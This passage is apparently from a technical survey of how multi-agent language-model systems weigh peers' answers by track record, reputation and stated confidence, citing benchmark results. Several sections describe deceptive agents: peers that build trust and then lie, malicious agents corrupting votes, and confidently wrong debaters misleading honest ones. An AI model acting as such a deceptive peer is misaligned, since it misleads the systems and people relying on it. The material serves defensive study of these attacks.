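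Agents sometimes helped the wrong partner. In an assembly task, the agent can support either the partner handling timing or the one handling how the parts fit together, at a cost of 0.6. Support would raise the timing partner's chance of success from 69% to about 85% and the other's from 55% to 77.5%. Sonnet supported the second partner, whose improvement was larger. But timing mattered more to the jobs that followed, so supporting the timing partner led to a total cost of 12.39, compared with 14.31 for supporting the other. Haiku supported the wrong partner in 10 of 74 such scenarios and Sonnet in eight, while Sol and DeepSeek never did.

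### From knowing the odds to acting on them

Models might make these mistakes because they misjudge how reliable their partners are. To test this, Chu and Huang reran 24 scenarios and told the models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states, given the rules and everything seen so far. They did not tell the models what each action would then cost.

Giving the models the correct probabilities helped surprisingly little. Qwen went from 12 fully correct scenarios to 20, but most of that gain came from replies that had been unreadable before. Among the 39 decisions where both runs had the same history and a valid answer, two improved and none got worse. No other model gained more than two scenarios, and Sol lost one. GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but introduced three new errors, and Haiku corrected six but introduced five. Most decisions were already right, which left limited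 room for improvement. But the errors that remained with the correct probabilities must arise when a model turns its beliefs into a choice.

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, got a much larger gain from a similar step. Their model, Qwen3-8B, had to find a prize in one of three boxes, and each box it checked before committing shrank the prize. Its decisions matched the best policy 23% of the time when it wasn't told how likely each box was to hold the prize, and 94% of the time when it was. With the same probabilities but step-by-step reasoning switched off, it matched only 20% of the time. The probabilities gave Qwen3-8B new information, whereas Chu and Huang's models could have worked them out from the prompt. Supplying probabilities is therefore likely to help most when an agent can't get them another way and can reason about how to use them.

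Other evidence also points to a gap between belief and action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activations and its preferences from its past moves, and measured how much expected value it lost by not taking the best action under its own beliefs. Reasoning before each move cut this loss from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the estimated beliefs became less precise. The measurement is rough, because the inferred preferences predicted only 45% of new moves after reasoning, with four moves to choose from.

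A developer might give an agent an explicit rule, such as "merge only if you are 90% sure". Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a model's degree of belief from its answers to many differently worded questions about one case, and then estimated how strong that belief had to be before the model acted. GPT-5.6 Terra's threshold was close to the one in its instructions. Weaker models' thresholds were further off, and shifted when the prompt described the same decision as a bet. Such a rule is therefore safer with a strong model.

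The partners in Chu and Huang's benchmark are all simulated and don't argue for their answers. The prompt also states the rules and costs, which a working agent would have to guess. Sol's near-perfect score therefore shows that it can plan well once it has the facts, but not that it would notice when a persuasive peer is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes two losses for people who take advice from AI, one from relying on it too much or too little and the other from failing to tell good advice from bad. The benchmark mainly measures the first, because its prompts explain how to interpret each piece of evidence. It also covers only three decisions at a time, with one run of each scenario.

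### The cost of checking everything

Checking can also delay a decision until it is too late. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, put four agents in a survival game that they could escape only if one of them volunteered the correct password. Checking a teammate's part of the password cost a coin, a wrong password killed the volunteer, and a round without a volunteer killed an agent at random. Four of the six models tested cut their checks by roughly 60–85% when a teammate was always right, but Gemini 2.5 Flash barely cut back. In the games where the teammate sometimes failed, Gemini made 5.6 checks per game and survived 44% of the time, while GPT-5.1 made 1.9 checks and survived 84% of the time. Rounds in which nobody volunteered accounted for 99% of Gemini's deaths. Hesitation is heavily penalized in this game, so these results apply best to work with tight deadlines.

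Models are inconsistent at judging when a check is worthwhile, so a developer can give that decision to a separate program. Wang and colleagues built a gate that runs after an agent plans an action and before the agent carries it out. The gate lists the remembered facts that the action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and runs a check only when the result could change whether the action should go ahead. On ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tool-use tasks, the gate stopped every harmful action based on a wrong memory and allowed every safe one. It spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed checking policy with the same information.

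The gate did less well on AppWorld, where Wang and colleagues transferred only its core decision rule. Without any checks, agents completed 35.5% of tasks and carried out harmful actions in 19% of cases. Checking everything cut harmful actions to 6.3% of cases but also cut task completion to 11%. With the gate, agents carried out harmful actions in 7.9% of cases and completed 28% of tasks, so it avoided most of the drop in completion that checking everything caused.

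## Weighting peers by their track record

An agent that can't judge an answer on its merits can still consider how often the peer that gave it has been right. A developer can turn that record into a weight, so that answers from reliable peers count for more when the agents vote. Mathematicians have worked out the exact weights to use in one simple case.

### The best weights for independent voters

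Suppose several peers vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patch will break an app. Both answers are equally likely beforehand, and no peer's errors depend on another's. The best weight for a peer with accuracy a is

w = log(a / (1 − a))

The fraction is the peer's odds of being right. By Bayes' rule, each independent vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by the voter's odds. Taking logarithms turns that multiplication into addition, so the side with the larger total weight is more likely to be right.

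Peers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 have odds of 9, 1.5 and 1.5, which give weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker peers have a combined weight of 0.81, so the strong peer outvotes them. If it votes yes and they vote no, the odds of yes are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1. The weighted vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple majority.

Weaker peers can still be useful. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, describe a group of five with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either of the two strong members alone is right 90% of the time, a simple majority 87.7%, and a weighted vote 92.7%. The weighted vote does best because the three weaker members break the tie when the two strong ones disagree. A peer that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One that is right 40% of the time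 gets −0.41, so its vote counts as evidence for the other answer.

The usual source for the rule is Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), though Shapley and Grofman also credit a 1979 proof by Shapley. They point out that a peer's weight depends only on its own accuracy, not on who else is voting. A developer can therefore store one number per peer, which is convenient in systems where agents come and go.

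Many questions have more than two possible answers. If a question has k options and a peer's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the peer's weight becomes log((k − 1)a / (1 − a)). With ten options, the three peers above have weights of 4.39, 2.60 and 2.60, so the two weaker peers now outvote the strong one if they agree. Their agreement is stronger evidence here because two peers with independent errors would seldom choose the same wrong answer out of nine.

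### What the rule takes for granted

The agent can easily drop the assumption of even starting odds by adding the logarithm of the real starting odds to the total. The assumption of independence is harder to drop because copies of one model may share mistakes. Two copies that always agree should share a single weight. Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting such voters into blocs and treating each bloc as one voter.

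The rule also requires the agent to know each peer's accuracy. Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, call this assumption very restrictive and often far from reality. In practice, an agent has to estimate accuracy from a peer's record, and Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show that no estimation method is best for every possible set of accuracies. If the agent puts the observed success rate directly into the formula, a peer that answered five out of five questions correctly gets infinite weight.

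One alternative is to weight each peer by its observed accuracy minus one half, which works even after a single question. But with this gentler weight, an agent can't take full advantage of one outstanding peer. Three peers at 0.7 would outvote one at 0.99, by 0.60 to 0.49, whereas with log-odds weights the better peer would win by 4.60 to 2.54. A Bayesian alternative starts every peer with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Five right answers out of five then give odds of 6 to 1 and a log-odds weight of 1.79.

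No weighting formula can make up for a short track record. A standard statistical test needs roughly 290 answers from each peer to distinguish one that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time.

Someone also has to grade the record, and the grader may be wrong. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models a judge that is itself right with probability j. To this judge, a peer with accuracy a appears to have an accuracy of

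ja + (1 − j)(1 − a)

If the judge is right 80% of the time, a peer with 90% accuracy appears to have 74% accuracy, and its weight falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A peer with 60% accuracy appears to have 56% and gets a weight of 0.24. If the judge only guesses, every peer appears to have 50% accuracy and gets zero weight.

Finally, the rule treats a peer's accuracy as fixed, but a peer with a motive to deceive could answer honestly until its weight is high and then lie about the one question that matters.

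### Keeping reputations without an answer key

Most agents never learn whether the answer to a finished task was correct, so a reputation system has to grade peers in some other way. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for groups that answer the same question, where some agents may be malicious. The system assumes that every agent keeps the same identity across tasks.

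MiniRep keeps running scores for each agent, including long-term and recent averages of its answer quality, a record of suspicious behavior, and a counter that shows whether the agent is temporarily restricted. It handles each new task in three steps.

MiniRep first gives each answer a quality score, which combines how well the answer agrees with the others and a verifier's estimate of its correctness. The verifier is a small language model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned to recognize right and wrong answers. A second, much smaller network checks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that other agents agree. In a group of ten, MiniRep can flag up to three readable answers as suspect.

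Second, it sets the voting weights. Leaving out some further penalties, the formula is

current weight = past weight × exp(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk)

An agent's past weight comes from its stored scores. A flagged answer gets a risk of at least 0.9, and MiniRep also multiplies its weight by 0.01. Before the quality adjustment, these two penalties cut the agent's weight to less than 0.001% of its past weight, regardless of its reputation.

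MiniRep also limits the influence of *clone groups*, meaning agents that run on the same model. A group of m clones can have a total weight of at most

largest member's weight × [1 + 0.15(√m − 1)]

Three equal clones together count for 1.11 agents, and nine count for 1.30. This is close to treating each model as one voter, as Shapley and Grofman's blocs do. It requires a registry of which agents share a model. In the tests, seven of the ten agents then vote, and MiniRep tries to include at least three different models among them. For math questions, MiniRep adds up the weights behind each equivalent answer and picks the answer with the largest total.

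Third, once the answer is final, MiniRep updates the stored scores. The long-term average moves slowly. The recent average moves 30% of the way toward a worse score but only 8% of the way toward a better one. If an agent gives 30 answers with a quality of 0.9 and then one with a quality of 0.1, its long-term average falls from 0.73 to 0.71 and its recent average from 0.85 to 0.63. It would need another 21 answers at 0.9 to bring the recent average back to 0.85. A flagged agent also stays restricted for at least three tasks, and its record of suspicion starts to fade faster only after a run of acceptable answers.

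The resulting reputation measures how well an agent satisfies the verifier and agrees with the group, not whether it is right. If most of the honest agents share a mistake, the one that avoids it may lose reputation.

### Reputation helps most under attack

Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep with ten agents running on models of different strength. They used 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks, MATH (competition problems), HumanEval Pro (programming) and GoEmotions (identifying the emotions in a short text). In the attacked runs, three of the ten agents could submit corrupted answers. The researchers varied the mix of models, the choice of malicious agents and the type of attack, which gave 112 attack conditions per benchmark. The agents did not debate, so every method received the same answers and differed only in how it combined them.

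The table compares MiniRep with two methods that ignore history and with two older reputation systems, Beta Reputation and EigenTrust. Beta Reputation weights each agent by its past share of good results. EigenTrust comes from file-sharing networks, where it combined participants' ratings of one another.

| Method | MATH, all honest | MATH, attacked | HumanEval Pro, all honest | HumanEval Pro, attacked |
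|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of all ten | 59.3% | 43.8% | 79.5% | 51.8% |
| Majority vote of seven chosen at random | 56.3% | 43.5% | 78.8% | 56.1% |
| Beta Reputation | 55.3% | 54.4% | 76.8% | 73.9% |
| EigenTrust | 56.0% | 42.0% | 76.5% | 77.9% |
| MiniRep | 66.8% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 78.2% |

With only honest agents, weighting by past performance did not help on these two benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues tested five methods that relied only on history, and none beat even a vote of seven randomly chosen agents. On GoEmotions, four of the five found the exact set of emotions more often than a majority vote did, but none beat it on a score that gives partial credit. In the attacked runs, a record of past performance clearly helped, because it let most of these methods reduce the influence of agents that kept submitting bad answers.

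MiniRep's 7.5-point lead over majority vote on honest MATH runs probably comes more from its grading of current answers than from reputation. The five older methods received the same quality scores, but only after each task, so they could not use them to weigh that task's answers. Zhang and colleagues did not test MiniRep without its learned graders, so the exact contribution of each part is unknown.

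Another experiment tested agents that behaved honestly for 30 tasks to build a reputation, then attacked on all the rest. When these agents ran on the strongest models, majority vote scored 45% on HumanEval Pro and TrueSkill, a rating system from online games, scored 51%. Beta Reputation reached 75%, EigenTrust 78% and MiniRep 81%. In a subtler version, only some of the malicious agents attacked at any one time. Over eight tests of the two strategies, MiniRep beat the best alternative five times, tied twice and lost once. It won by one to three points, or one to three tasks out of 100.

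MiniRep did this without catching most of the attackers. Its combined detector flagged about 35% of corrupted math answers and about 10% of corrupted programs. On MATH, corrupted answers entered the voting pool on 51% of the tasks under attack with MiniRep and 31% with Beta Reputation. When corrupted answers were in the pool, the final answer matched one of them 26% of the time with MiniRep and 41% with Beta Reputation. Low quality scores seem to have protected the vote even when the detector missed the attack.

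MiniRep also held up against two kinds of attack its graders had not seen in training, scoring 61.0% and 62.4% on MATH. But no attacker in these tests tried to fool the verifier, and none could escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name.

### A different record for each situation

A single score can't show that a peer is good at algebra but bad at economics. *Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates a peer's reliability from past debates that resemble the current one.

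Each agent keeps a memory of earlier debate rounds. Each entry records the question, a summary of the discussion, how much the agents agreed, each agent's answer, and who was right. During a new debate, the agent retrieves a few similar entries. When the group is divided, it favors relevant cases that ended well. As agreement grows, it looks for more varied cases, including some it got wrong, because a confident majority may share a misconception.

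The agent then compares each peer's current response with what that peer said in the retrieved cases:

reliability = sum of (similarity × 1 if the peer was right, 0 if wrong) / sum of similarities

Suppose a peer was right in two past cases, with similarities to the current case of 0.9 and 0.4, and wrong in a third, with a similarity of 0.7. Its reliability is 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. The agent sees the peer's response with a "high confidence" label if reliability is above 0.55 and a "low confidence" label if it is below 0.45. Jin and colleagues' theory calls for a numerical weight, but a developer can't apply one directly to what a model reads, so the label only suggests how much attention the response deserves. The label differs from weights based on a peer's stated confidence because the peer doesn't choose it.

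In tests with three agents and three rounds, the full method raised average accuracy over ordinary debate from 57.1% to 60.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 77.1% to 78.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 48.4% to 50.5% for Gemma-3-4B. Much of this gain came from showing the agents the retrieved cases. When Jin and colleagues removed the cases from the prompt but kept the labels, the gains over ordinary debate were 0.5, 1.1 and 0 points, respectively. Each test appears to have used the same model for all three agents, which leaves little difference in reliability for the labels to reflect. A group of different models might benefit more.

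The labels had a larger effect when most agents started out wrong. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B agents changed their answers between rounds in those debates, with and without the labels.

| Benchmark | Right to wrong, no labels | Right to wrong, labels | Wrong to right, no labels | Wrong to right, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 29.4% | 22.2% | 9.5% | 12.7% |
| Economics | 14.8% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 17.2% |
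| Engineering | 41.0% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 16.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 26.9% | 20.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |

On MATH500 and TruthfulQA, the labels reduced harmful revisions and increased beneficial ones. Greater caution alone would have reduced both, so the labels appear to have helped the agents tell when to revise. By contrast, the "team leader" labels in Qu and colleagues' experiment carried no information about accuracy and swayed models about equally toward right and wrong answers.

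The method requires knowing how past debates turned out. Jin and colleagues got this from the benchmarks' answer keys, though they suggest that a verifier or the result of running a program could replace them. They built the memory beforehand and kept it fixed, so it would become outdated if the tasks changed. A memory full of mistaken debates could also strengthen a false consensus. The retrieval and scoring add computation to every round.

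### Reading the record before the answers

A developer could also give an agent the raw history and let it work out whom to trust. Zhou and colleagues found that small models use such a history poorly if they see it together with the current answers.

Researchers put each model with two peers, one that was always right and one that was always wrong, and showed it both peers' answers to five earlier questions. After training the models with GRPO to give correct final answers, they swapped the peers' roles, so the peer with the good record now gave a wrong answer and the other gave the right one. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. But when the peers explained their reasoning, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on math and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on coding. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy also barely changed. The models were choosing between the current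 answers and mostly ignoring the record.

The models that weren't swayed by a misleading record had still learned to rely on their peers, and they did badly when both peers were wrong. Qwen2.5-3B fell to 48.7% on math, compared with 64.9% for the same model trained to work alone. It fell to 5.4% when the peers gave answers without reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues' method, Epistemic Context Learning, forces the model to use the peers' history by splitting the task into two stages. In the first stage, the model receives only the history and writes a profile of each peer. Because it doesn't yet have the current question or the peers' answers to it, a persuasive argument in those answers can't influence the profiles. In the second stage, the model receives the question, the current answers and the profiles, but not the history.

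The split helped even without training. On coding questions where the peers gave only answers, Qwen2.5-3B improved from 50.0% to 75.7% and Llama-3.2-3B from 37.8% to 63.5%. When the peers also gave their reasoning, the two models gained about 7 to 11 points on math and coding.

When peers gave only answers, training with a reward for just the final answer barely increased the advantage of using two stages, perhaps because that reward is a weak measure of the profile's quality. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a *peer-recognition reward*, which gives the model one point if it correctly names the most trustworthy peer at the end of the first stage. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-3B when peers gave only answers.

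| Training | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, reward for the final answer | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| One stage, both rewards | 62.2% | 55.4% |
| Two stages, reward for the final answer | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| Two stages, both rewards | 81.1% | 89.2% |

The last version scored 100% on both when peer reasoning was included. In single-stage training, the extra reward did harm because the model could guess the reliable peer from the current answers without using the history.

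Zhou and colleagues' main tests used four peers and harder questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA. In the adversarial version, one peer always defended the correct answer and the other three argued for wrong ones. The table shows MMLU-Pro results when the peers explained their reasoning, including a swap in which the peer with the perfect record was suddenly wrong. Only the two Qwen models had extra training.

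| Model | Alone | With peers, no history | With profiles | With profiles, peers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | 78.9% | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 71.1% | 82.2% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 87.8% | 98.9% | 65.6% |

Qwen3-4B with profiles beat the much larger Qwen3-30B without history, which scored 81.1%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 100% on GPQA, up from 90% alone. But the reliable peer in this version had the answer key, so a model only needed to identify that peer and follow its answers.

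The gains were smaller in a more natural version, where the peers were Gemini 3 Flash and three much weaker models, all trying to answer correctly. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.2 went from 85.6% without history to 86.7% with profiles, a difference of one question out of 90. Gemini 3 Flash, which could gain little from a peer that was another copy of itself, dropped from 92.5% to 85.0% on GPQA, or three questions out of 40.

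The history also didn't show which past answers were correct, so the model had to grade them itself, like the imperfect judge in *Towards Group Learning*. Five models identified the reliable peer in 82% to 100% of cases on MMLU-Pro. On the harder GPQA, the larger models still did so in at least 85% of cases, but the two small Qwen models did so in only 40% to 53%, compared with 25% for guessing. The agents that most need a reliable peer may therefore be the least able to identify one. Two past questions were often enough in these tests, but only because one peer was always right and the rest were always wrong. Peers with accuracies of 70% and 80% would be far harder to tell apart.

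### When the trusted peer is wrong

The swap hardly affected models trained in a single stage, but it seriously harmed models that use profiles. The two trained Qwen models scored 4 and 14 points lower than they did alone, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 20 points lower. Zhou and colleagues read this as proof that the profiles work, since the models clearly rely on them. It also means a peer with a good record can mislead these models more easily.

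The risk is worth taking if the trusted peer fails rarely enough, and how rarely depends on how good the agent is alone. If every failure had the same effect as the swap, Qwen3-4B would do better trusting the peer than working alone until the peer failed on about 82% of questions. For Gemini 3 Flash, the limit would be about 40%. On GPQA, when peers gave only their answers, Gemini scored 90.0% alone, 97.5% with profiles and 35.0% after the swap, which lowers its limit to 12%.

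GPT-5-mini was the exception. It lost only about 7 points in the swap and still scored higher than it did when working alone, which suggests that it checked the trusted peer's answer against its own reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues tried to give other models the same protection by having each one answer the question independently and adding that answer to the second stage. On GPQA, when all four peers were wrong and gave only their answers, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 35.0% to 55.0% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 45.0% to 65.0%. Accuracy under normal conditions stayed the same or rose in most tests. But Gemini still did worse than the 72.5% it scored when it saw the same wrong answers with no history, so the independent answer only partly offset the effect of misplaced trust.

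## Sharing confidence, and peers that overstate it

A track record shows how often a peer is right, but not whether it is right this time. Two teammates with equal records may both blame the timeout, although one has read the server log and the other is guessing. If each peer states its confidence in its answer, the receiver can give more weight to the one with better grounds. This helps only if the stated confidence is accurate, and a peer has several reasons to overstate it.

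### Where the number comes from

One of the three main ways developers can get a confidence from a language model is to ask it for a number, such as 85 out of 100. This works with any model, but the model can write any number, even one that doesn't match how likely its answer is to be right.

Confidence can also be calculated from the probabilities that the model gave each token as it wrote the answer. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) multiplies the probabilities of the answer's n tokens and takes the nth root, so that a long answer doesn't score low just because it is long. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a confidence of about 0.80.

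Finally, developers can ask a model the same question several times and use how often its answers agree to estimate its confidence. If seven out of ten answers match, the estimated confidence is 70%. Asking ten times takes ten times the computation, and a model that keeps making the same mistake will look certain.

The receiving agent may read the confidence score next to the answer. A program can also use the score to weight votes, pick the most confident answer, or trigger a check when confidence is low.

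### Rewarding honest numbers

*Confidence calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a peer is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. A calibrated confidence can replace accuracy in the log-odds weights used for track records. But even a calibrated peer's confidence may not help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a peer that states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence.

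A *scoring rule* grades a stated confidence once the truth is known. The Brier score is (r − y)², where r is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. If a peer believes its answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The peer can control only the last term, which is zero when it reports its actual confidence. A peer that is 70% sure has an expected score of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.288 if it reports 98%. Overstating its confidence therefore worsens its expected score by 0.28², or 0.078.

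The logarithmic score, another common rule, penalizes confident errors more heavily. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the peer gave to what happened. A wrong answer at 98% confidence receives a penalty of 0.96 under the Brier score and 3.91 under the logarithmic score. At 99.9%, the Brier penalty is just under 1, while the logarithmic penalty rises to 6.91.

### How one overconfident peer wins

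Suppose a program adds up log-odds weights and takes each peer's stated confidence at face value. A wrong peer that claims 98% gets a weight of log(0.98/0.02) = 3.89, and an honest peer at 70% gets log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Four honest peers have a combined weight of 3.39, which is too little to outweigh the wrong one. Five have enough, at 4.24, but the program then gives the right answer only a 59% chance. If the wrong peer claims 99.9%, it takes nine honest peers to outweigh it. If it claims 100%, its weight is infinite and no number of honest peers is enough.

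A confident peer can also mislead an agent that reads its peers' messages instead of using this formula. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) ran three-agent debates on hard math problems. In some debates, they made one agent argue confidently for a wrong answer. The other, honest agents ran on Llama-3.1-70B. The first two columns describe what the honest agents did after first reading their peers' answers, and the last gives their accuracy at the end of the debate.

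| Third agent | Answers changed | Changes that ended in a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of Llama | 12.3% | 89.1% | 42% |
| A different model, honest | 42.2% | 35.2% | 71% |
| The same different model, confidently wrong | 44.2% | 90.0% | 22% |

The middle column includes changes from one wrong answer to another. It barely differs between the first and last rows because it was already near its maximum. But the honest agents changed their answers far more often when the confident peer was present, so changes to a wrong answer rose from 11% to about 40% of all their answers.

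Nilayam and colleagues calculate that adding a different model is worthwhile unless the chance that it is hostile exceeds a break-even point, which is about 98% for these Llama agents. This figure is probably too high because it relies on the saturated middle column. Using final accuracy instead gives a break-even point of about 59%, since an honest newcomer adds 29 points and a hostile one removes 20.

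### What a stated number is worth

Peers can overstate their confidence without being hostile. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of ten copies of one small model over three rounds of debate. On GSM-Hard, a set of math word problems with unusually large numbers, copies of Ministral-3-8B reported an average confidence of 98.1 out of 100 afterward but were right 14.4% of the time.

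The agents' confidence scores were a poor guide to accuracy even before the debate began. On GSM-Hard, between 78.5% and 95.6% of the scores were exactly 100, depending on the model, so log-odds weights would have been useless. After three rounds, the scores tracked accuracy less well in teams that had debated than in teams whose agents had worked alone. The table shows how many points more confident the agents were when right than when wrong. In one control, each agent revised its own answer alone, and in another, it read reasoning about unrelated problems.

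| Model and test | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 1.9 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 7.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the small gap between confidence in right and wrong answers to conformity, which they think raises confidence in both. But the gap was about as small after unrelated reasoning as after debate, so reading any outside reasoning may be enough to make a small model's confidence a less reliable sign of whether its answer is right. All these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

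Agreement among agents is also a poor measure of confidence once they have talked. On MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult MMLU subjects, 90.1% of the Qwen copies on a team agreed after debate, compared with 81.7% after revising alone, but the debating teams were right less often (60.7% vs. 66.7%). *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) calls this "communication-induced over-confidence" and corrects for it by comparing the group with a hypothetical one whose members answer independently. A simpler precaution is to count agreement before the agents exchange messages.

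### Correcting the numbers before anyone reads them

If a peer overstates its confidence in a regular way, a developer can learn the pattern from questions with known answers and correct for it. Lin and Hooi tried this in debates between GPT-4o-mini and either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. They compared three corrections:

- *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw confidence into estimated accuracy.
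- *Histogram binning* sorts answers into confidence ranges and replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its range.
- *Temperature scaling* divides the model's internal scores by a constant, which makes its probabilities less extreme if the constant is above 1. It only works for token probabilities.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the two pairs of models and four benchmarks. Debates without any confidence averaged 72.7%.

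| Source of confidence | Uncorrected | Platt | Histogram | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 75.1% | 76.3% | 74.1% | – |
| Token probabilities | 74.4% | 76.0% | 75.1% | 75.7% |

More than half of the gain came from sharing any confidence at all, and Platt scaling added another 1.2 to 1.6 points. Correcting the confidence scores did not always help. When GPT-4o-mini debated Llama on the MATH benchmark, uncorrected stated confidence gave 73.0% and Platt scaling gave 72.5%. Histogram binning made stated confidence less useful on average.

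Some of the gain also came from how the system settled disagreements. When two answers conflicted, it took the more confident one instead of choosing at random, as it did without confidence information. But the individual debaters improved too. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama's own final accuracy rose from 69.3% to 75.0% with corrected versions of the stated confidence numbers.

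Platt scaling can put two models' confidence scores on the same scale, though it can't change which of a single model's answers ranks as most confident. In MMLU debates where GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 disagreed, Lin and Hooi measured how often the correct model had the higher token-based confidence. Without scaling, it did 60.8% of the time at first and 27.3% after a round of debate, which means the more confident model was usually wrong by then. With Platt scaling, the figures were 66.8% and 57.5%.

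A correction learned on one kind of question may not suit another. Sharma, Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench*, therefore fit a separate correction curve for each agent in each domain, such as medicine or finance. They use *isotonic regression*, which can fit any curve that never falls. If an agent claims 90% confidence on medical questions but deserves only 60%, the system treats its future claims of 90% as 60%. The system uses another language model's grades of the agent's answers to estimate what confidence it deserves, so the curve inherits that model's mistakes.

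Using the corrected confidence alone reduced harmful actions only slightly. Harmful actions were unsafe medical advice, transactions that broke financial rules, and factually wrong or unsupported statements. When Sharma and colleagues added checks that don't depend on confidence, such as whether an agent's citations are valid and its information is current, harmful actions fell to about 10–13% of their original number. Using one domain's checks and curves in another raised the rate of harmful actions by 25–35% compared with using them in their own domain.

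A correction curve can't recover information that the reported confidence doesn't contain. If an agent reports 100 for every answer, the curve replaces each 100 with the agent's average accuracy, which is just its track record.

### Training agents to state and use confidence

A developer who controls the models can train them to produce better confidence scores in the first place. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a simplified mathematical model of debate in which identical agents give every answer equal weight. On average, debate in this model neither raises nor lowers an agent's belief in the correct answer. They prove that this belief tends to rise if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more often right. With uncorrected scores, confident answers may not be more often right, as happened after a round of debate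 between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4.

Zhu and colleagues used GRPO to train models to state a confidence from 0 to 10 and to use the confidence scores they received from others. The reward combined a point for a correct answer with a logarithmic score for the stated confidence. Five copies of a model then debated for five rounds. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
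|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate after confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |

Training offset the harm from ordinary debate and added a further 1 to 2 points over a vote. Some of that gain could come from extra practice at choosing answers. To isolate the effect of the confidence reward, Zhu and colleagues also trained models without it. When both versions started from a deliberately varied set of answers, the confidence reward added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

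Confidence seems to matter more in delegation, where the receiver depends on work it hasn't done. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) had one agent search for the answer to part of a question and pass its report to a second agent, which searched further and answered the whole question. They trained the first agent for both accuracy and calibration, then trained the second on the first one's actual reports. The second agent's training put extra weight on the parts of its response that changed when the first agent's confidence was hidden.

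The trained agent ran more searches when the reported confidence was low. Fan and colleagues then changed the reported confidence to see how much the agent relied on it. They ran the same test on math problems, where the second agent reviewed a complete solution.

| Confidence the second agent received | Search handoff | Math review |
|---|---|---|
| The real number | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| None | 50.0% | 77.4% |
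| A random number | 49.3% | 73.1% |
| None, in a system trained without confidence | 47.5% | 72.9% |

In the search task, removing the confidence number lowered performance by 9 points. In the math task, the reviewer could judge the solution itself and did almost as well without the number, but a random number lowered its performance by more than 5 points. An agent that has learned to use confidence can therefore be misled by false confidence, even on tasks it could have done without a confidence number.

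Confidence that the agents wrote as text worked less well than confidence computed from the model's internal scores for two designated tokens. On logic questions, the first agent's written confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Combining two agents' confidence

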